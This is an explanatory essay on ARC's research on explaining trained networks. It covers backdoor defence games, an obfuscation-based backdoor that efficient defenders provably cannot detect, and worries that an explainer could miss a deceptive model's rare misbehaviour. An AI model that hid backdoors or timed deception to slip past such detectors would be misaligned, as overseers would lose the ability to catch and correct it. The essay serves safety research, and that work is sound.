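Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that anyone could always find an explanation by studying a finished network. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites a program to hide its workings without changing its behavior. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might calculate (a + b)² and another a² + 2ab + b². If both were padded to the same length and obfuscated, nobody could feasibly tell which formula the programmer used.

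According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that this kind of obfuscation is possible. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore a way to do it with reversible circuits, by making many small random changes that preserve what the circuit does. Their construction depends on an obfuscator for random circuits of limited length and on a new assumption about how long random reversible circuits look.

Obfuscation hides explanations without removing them. Suppose someone obfuscates the circuit that flips every bit. The obfuscated circuit still has property P, and there is still a short π, consisting of the original circuit and the random choices made during obfuscation. A verifier could repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches the obfuscated circuit. But someone with only the obfuscated circuit might have no feasible way to find π.

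Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic obfuscator. However, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since most of their workings remain hidden from the people who study them. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each new structure as it enters the weights, instead of trying to undo the obfuscation afterwards.

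Alignment Research Center made this idea precise in the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, mentioned earlier. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The claim is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every T there is an explaining algorithm H that turns the same seed into an explanation H(s). H takes at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. G must be mechanistic and keep to the same time limit as in the original principle. For every tolerance ε, its error must satisfy

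E_{c,s}[ ( G(T(s), H(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[ Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)] ].

As before, c is the context and x is the rest of the input. The seed includes all the random choices made in training, so H can follow the whole run.

If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the total cost doubles, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. The conjecture would still hold if explaining took a thousand times as long as training, but few developers would pay for that. The conjecture also allows a different explaining algorithm H for each training algorithm T, so someone would still have to design one for the training methods developers use. Anyone who had only a model's finished weights, without a record of its training, couldn't use this approach.

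### When a defender can recognise a backdoor

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies what a defender can do with a finished model and a single suspicious input. It describes a game involving a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a given size.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
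2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the function and run it on random inputs from D, but has no copy of the other function to compare it with. The input matters because an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect from the model alone. Goldwasser and her co-authors showed this in 2022, as *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains.

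Choosing the trigger at random makes defence possible. Otherwise, the attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on ε and the *VC dimension* of F. The VC dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways, if the points are not on one line. No set of four points allows all 16 ways, so d is 3 for straight lines. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights.

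Christiano and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) ),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but may do no better than guessing if ε is much larger.

To win, the defender trains replacements for the suspect function. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in 10 million. The defender runs the suspect function on 2.5 million random inputs and uses the results to train a replacement, which predicts the output on the input in question. If f and f* agree on all of the random inputs, a known method predicts f's output with an error rate of at most 0.04%. The chance that they differ on any of the random inputs is at most one in four, so the defender repeats the process with new random inputs and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with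 the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

This doesn't work when the attacker can change more inputs. The attacker can choose d inputs that F can label in every possible way, give them random labels, and then flip the trigger's label. This changes the label of only a fraction 1/d of the inputs, but the new label looks as random as the others.

The results are different when the defender has to work in polynomial time. If the functions in F can be learned efficiently, an efficient defence also exists, because the defender only needs to learn and vote. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can.

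In this attack, the original function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random. The attacker changes the output only on the trigger, then uses indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the change. Without the key, the defender can predict the original output on the trigger only negligibly better than by guessing.

### A defence that examines the mechanism

Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its output by checking a series of input bits. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues can defend polynomial-size trees in the time it takes to run one tree.

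Counting the questions shows why a fast defence is possible. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints and a backdoor can affect at most one input in 10^15. Such a tree asks more than 20 questions on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, so the original tree almost certainly reaches its output for the trigger within 20 questions.

If the backdoored tree also asked at most 20 questions about the trigger, the two trees together would ask at most 40. They would disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to those questions. At least one input in 2^40, or about one in 10^12, would do so, which is a far larger fraction than the attacker is allowed to change. The backdoored tree must therefore ask more than 20 questions about the trigger, so the defender can flag any input that leads to more than 20.

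This resembles what ARC wants from mechanistic anomaly detection because it examines how the tree reached its output, without requiring the defender to learn what the output should have been. But nobody has an equivalent of the question count for neural networks in general.

### What the theorems imply for anomaly detection

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient anomaly detector can work on every possible model using only the finished model and the new input. ARC expected recognising a trigger to be far easier than finding one. That may usually be true, but in Christiano and colleagues' attack even recognising the trigger is infeasible.

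A detector could still work on the networks that ordinary training produces, or use information from the training run. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the original function from the backdoored one, which supports ARC's plan to build explanations during training.

The possibility result at first looks encouraging for detecting deceptive alignment. If a model misbehaved on much more than 1/d of its inputs, the misbehaviour would show up often during training, and training would remove it. Any remaining misbehaviour should therefore be rare enough for the defender to win.

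But *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives reasons to doubt that the defender's strategy would work in practice. A deceptive model decides when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger isn't random. A replacement trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

### Small networks without an explanation

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, shows how hard explanations are to find even without deliberate obfuscation. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The table covers three of these, including the ten-weight network that ARC used to test surprise accounting. For each size of task, ARC also built a better network by hand.

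| Weights | Numbers in the list | Trained network's accuracy | Hand-built network's accuracy | How far the explanation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Predicts the error rate with far less computing than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Covers five of 16 neurons and gives no adequate estimate |

In the 432-weight network, ARC understands some neurons quite precisely. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the most recent one. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. After the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9, these two neurons are at about 1.2 and 0.7. A third holds the largest number so far minus the most recent one. Two others hold the same difference, but each leaves a particular earlier number out of the maximum.

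Leaving out one number at a time and taking the maximum of the rest helps find the second-largest number in a list. With the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second largest. ARC's hand-built network uses 22 neurons to calculate such a maximum for each of the ten positions.

However, building a better network doesn't explain the trained one. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its own design. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the errors in ARC's approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. Outside researchers have since described more of the network's behaviour, but mainly by observing its activations, whereas ARC wants an estimate deduced from the weights.

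ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. This is hard because an estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

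These results are discouraging because language models can easily do the same tasks, so a method that explained language models should also be able to explain these networks. But the analysis of these three networks mostly tests how well people can analyse finished weights, and it doesn't test ARC's bet that an algorithm can find explanations while a network trains.

### Whether an explainer would miss rare behaviour

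Matolcsi worries mainly about how an automatic explainer would use a limited computing budget. In the plan he knew at ARC, the explainer would start with whatever was easiest to explain and mattered most according to its scoring rule. A tendency to deceive might barely affect the model's training performance, so the budget could run out before the explainer reached it.

The explainer also has to accept some facts without explanation. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training text, and nothing inside the network gives a deeper reason. But if the explainer could accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact, it could miss deception entirely. If it accepted too little, and a model had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, the explainer might use all its compute rediscovering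 gravity.

ARC considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search, so that the explainer would focus on why the detector rarely reports a catastrophe. Matolcsi says ARC had no plan for tracing this back to the relevant parts of the model.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed and no longer seemed to require this kind of choice. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that happens within a computation and to accept only facts about outside data. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation of about a trillion numbers, which would help an estimator answer any typical question about the network. The estimator would compute minor details as needed, so the explanation wouldn't have to include them. A very specific question might require some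 extra advice, about as long as the question.

This is a clearer goal, but matching sampling wouldn't guarantee that the estimator detects rare behaviour. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe with probability p. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², and the matching sampling principle allows an error of ε²p(1 − p), so zero is accurate enough whenever p is below about ε². With enough time for 10,000 samples, the estimator could output zero for any catastrophe rarer than about one in 10,000. To detect rarer ones in the same time, it would have to do much better than sampling, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

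Christiano accepts that ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to include. He wants roughly the facts that the model has learned, and expects that modelling everything needed to predict the model's loss would cover them. He doesn't think "this model always behaves well" would count as a basic fact, because stating it requires specifying the model, which makes it about as complicated as the model. The explainer should prefer simpler facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack". ARC hasn't tested this and plans to solve the purely computational case first.

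### Christiano's odds

Christiano thinks that explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, developers who can find a network by gradient descent could find its explanation the same way. He has some optimism because mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand.

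He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To do so, ARC would have to automatically and efficiently find explanations of trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and use these explanations to answer questions it can't answer by sampling. Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, and his own estimate is much lower. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months.
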